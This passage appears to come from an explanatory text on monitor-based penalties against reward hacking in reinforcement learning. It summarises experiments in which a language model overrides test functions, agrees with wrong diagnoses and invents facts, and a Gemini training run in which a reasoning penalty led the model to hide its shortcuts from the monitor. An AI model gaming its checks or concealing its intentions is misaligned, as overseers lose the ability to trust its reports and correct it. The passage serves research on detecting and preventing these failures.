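Patterns in the errors also limit the benefit of adding monitors. Suppose three monitors each have a p of 0.9 and a q of 0.1, and the robot loses λ if at least two of them flag a run. If their errors are independent, the combined p is 0.972 and the combined q is 0.028, so the break-even penalty falls from 25 to about 21. If all three share a broken camera, the extra monitors provide no benefit.

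### Three tasks with loopholes

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested many ways of using a monitor in training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on three tasks, each with a loophole that the model learned to exploit without prompting. They ran each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. They had published an early version of one task, with some preliminary results, in a December 2025 blog post.

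In the coding task, the model gets a reward of 3 if its program passes the tests and 0.5 if the program compiles. The prompt names the function that will run the tests. If the model writes its own function with that name, the new function replaces the real one and can report that a wrong program passed.

In the medical task, each patient's question includes a suggested diagnosis that is right half the time. The model earns a reward of 1 for matching a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion, so always agreeing with the patient would earn about 0.75 on average. A model that ignored the suggestions would earn a higher reward only if its own answers were right more than 75% of the time, and this model's initial accuracy was about 25%.

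In the third task, the model writes a short biography of a famous person and earns reward for accuracy, good writing and the number of facts, which counts double. The model learned to invent facts. Its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of its facts that a reference article supported fell from 0.23 to 0.11. When the number of facts did not count double, training raised that share to 0.49.

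### Real monitors compared with random errors

The experiments used two kinds of monitor. One was a larger language model that judged each answer, given a general description of cheating that didn't mention the loophole. The other was a *probe*, a small classifier applied to the network's internal activity. In the coding task, the standard penalty for a flagged answer was 3, the same as the reward for passing the tests. In most runs the model still learned to cheat, and the trained models solved far fewer problems than models trained without the loophole.

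For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with purely random errors by flipping some of the true labels. With a 90% accurate monitor, cheating earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. When cheating starts to rise sharply, the model solves about 35% of problems honestly, so an honest attempt earns more, with an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Before any penalty, cheating earns 3.5 and an honest attempt earns 1.55, so the instrumental value of cheating is 1.95. Dividing this by p − q gives each monitor's break-even penalty. The figures for the real monitors come from tests on answers the researchers had collected separately.

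| Monitor in the coding task | p | q | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 0.70 | 0.30 | 4.9 |
| Language-model judge | 0.67 | 0.04 | 3.1 |
| Probe, strict setting | 0.13 | 0.01 | 16.0 |
| Probe, standard setting | 0.51 | 0.10 | 4.7 |
| Probe, sensitive setting | 0.88 | 0.40 | 4.0 |

A penalty of 3 is large enough to deter cheating only with the simulated monitor that has 90% accuracy, although it is nearly enough with the judge. A planner would have cheated under either real monitor at its standard setting, so the size of the penalty partly explains their poor results. The table also shows that a false-flag rate can transfer badly from one kind of data to another. The researchers chose the three probe settings to flag 1%, 5% and 10% of honest answers in a separate set of data, but in the coding task the most sensitive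 setting flagged about 40%.

The arithmetic does not fully explain the results. The simulated monitor with 70% accuracy did at least as well as the real monitors, although its break-even penalty is higher than the judge's. A comparison between two judges is stronger evidence. Before training, Qwen3 235B and the more capable GLM 5.1 had almost the same p (0.673 and 0.670) and q (0.035 and 0.042). But after training, models trained under GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, against 12.7% for those trained under Qwen3 235B, and they cheated less.

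Wong and colleagues conclude that designers should look for monitors whose errors are robust and unrelated to one another, instead of relying on accuracy measured before training. They add that the comparison of judges needs more testing. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict improved one judge and made another worse.

A monitor can perform much worse once the model's training begins. In the biography task, the probe detected 68% of cheating answers in its own training data, but only about 30% of those the model produced when cheating rose sharply. At the same setting, it had wrongly flagged about 32% of honest answers in an earlier test. If that rate stayed the same, the probe flagged honest answers about as often as cheating ones, and no penalty based on it could have deterred the model from cheating.

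A probe trained on examples of the actual loophole, collected from three unmonitored coding runs, did much better. When the researchers repeated those runs with the new probe, the model never took up cheating, and the probe also suppressed cheating in seven further runs. But to collect the examples, the designer has to let the model cheat first and know how to recognise the cheating.

### Stronger penalties

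The researchers also tried penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6 points, which are 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for a correct program. In some runs the model lost the full amount whenever the monitor's score crossed a threshold. In others the penalty was *graded*, so an answer with a score of 0.4 lost 40% of the full amount.

Neither the lowest weight, 1.5, nor a probe at its strict setting reduced cheating. This is consistent with the break-even penalties in the table, which are all above 1.5 and reach 16 for the strict probe. Cheating became less common as the penalty made up more of the total reward.

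With graded penalties at the highest weight, however, 40% of runs collapsed and the model gave only wrong answers. A graded penalty lowers the reward for nearly every answer. If honest answers had an average score of 0.2, the highest weight would remove 1.2 of the 1.55 points they earn. This is another form of the inaction trap. A designer who counted only cheating would have recorded these runs as successes, but Wong and colleagues counted them as failures.

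They nonetheless recommend a sensitive monitor, even if it raises many false flags. This makes sense if missed violations are the main problem, but it can also deter honest attempts. With the sensitive probe in the table, honest attempts would earn a negative reward once the penalty exceeded 3.9, just below the break-even point of 4.0. A planner that could avoid every flag by giving useless answers would switch to them directly from cheating, as the robot does when p is 0.6 and q is 0.5.

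### Dropping flagged answers

Another option is to leave flagged answers out of training. The model then receives neither reward nor penalty for them, and they do not affect the average that the training procedure compares other answers with. If a flag is false, the designer loses one training example, but the model does not learn to avoid honest work.

Dropping flagged runs also deters the robot much less than penalising them. If the monitor catches 90% of door runs, the other 10% stay in training and still return 90, while the detour returns 70, so training favours the door. A better monitor slows this down, but only one that catches every door run stops it. A penalty above 25 would make the average door run earn less than the average detour, even with a q of 0.1.

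The results fit this reasoning. When Wong and colleagues dropped the answers that a probe had flagged, some runs still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. With judges, dropping answers had no benefit over penalising them. A model can learn to evade a monitor when flagged answers are penalised. Dropping the answers reduced this risk when the monitor was a probe, so they recommend it in that case.

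If the monitor flags most attempts at a problem, dropping the flagged attempts also leaves few to compare, so the model learns little from that problem. When false flags follow a pattern, dropping could remove a whole type of honest work from the training data.

### Easier tasks

A designer can also reduce the gain from cheating by using easier problems. If the model solves a share s of the coding problems honestly, cheating gains it 3(1 − s) points per problem. On the standard problems, s started at 20%, so the gain was 2.4. The researchers also made an easier set of the same size, where s started at 49% and the gain was about 1.5. For a monitor with a p of 0.9 and a q of 0.1, switching to the easier set lowers the break-even penalty from 3.0 to 1.9.

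Training on easier problems reduced cheating both with and without monitors. Without a monitor, every run learned to cheat on the standard problems, but only 60% did on the easy ones. Cheating also began about 70 training steps later on average, and the final models solved about four percentage points more of the same test problems. Doubling the length of training on the easy set hardly changed the results, so the easier problems seem to have done more than delay the cheating.

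Cheating always earned more, even on the easy problems, so a planner that knew about the loophole would have cheated in every unmonitored run. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards for honest answers counteract the tendency to cheat. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens habits.

### Combining the improvements

The researchers then applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones and used a more capable judge. When using probes, they dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them.

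In the medical task, the improved judge reduced agreement with wrong suggestions to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance. The improved probe did nearly as well, with a small loss. The behaviour did not disappear, because the model had already agreed with some wrong suggestions before training.

In the biography task, the improved judge stopped the model from inventing facts on a large scale, although the original judge had made no difference. The share of supported facts was 0.32, compared with 0.11 for the unmonitored model and 0.49 for the model without the loophole. The improved probe reduced cheating only slightly, and here the easier problems and dropping flagged answers made the results a little worse.

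Wong and colleagues emphasise that no method fully removed the cheating without reducing performance. In their view, monitoring should supplement careful task design, not replace it. Their experiments used one small model and tasks with known loopholes, so a designer who does not know what form the cheating will take should probably expect worse results.

### A penalty on written reasoning

A monitor may also judge the wrong part of the model's output. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty meant for shortcuts accidentally fell on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's approach to the safety of its latest model.

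During training, terms associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the model did not become more honest. Features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model continued to discuss shortcuts about as often as before.

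If the 26% rise is a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number it took without mentioning them would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A designer who tracked only the wording would have seen a large improvement.

The avoidance-cost rule explains why this happens so easily. The model may lose a good deal of task reward by giving up a shortcut, but it loses almost none by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning, so even a small penalty on mentioning it makes leaving it out the better choice. The comparison run supports the conclusion that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, but it does not show that the penalty caused the rise in their use, which ordinary training might have produced anyway.

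OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warned that penalising a model's written reasoning can lead it to hide its intentions. Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, so that it can still learn from what its models write, according to a passage of its report quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. This means giving up some penalties that might have worked.

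A fall in the number of flagged runs is not enough for the designer to tell whether the robot uses the fire door less or is just caught less often. Suppose the robot uses the door on half of its runs, and the monitor flags 90% of the runs that use it (p = 0.9) and 10% of those that don't (q = 0.1). The monitor then flags 50% of all runs. After training with a penalty, it flags 18%. This would happen if the robot now used the door on only 10% of runs, but also if it used the door as often as before in ways that the monitor catches only 26% of the time, with the same rate of false flags. To find out which has happened, the designer needs a check that played no part in the training, such as a person who watches a random sample of runs.
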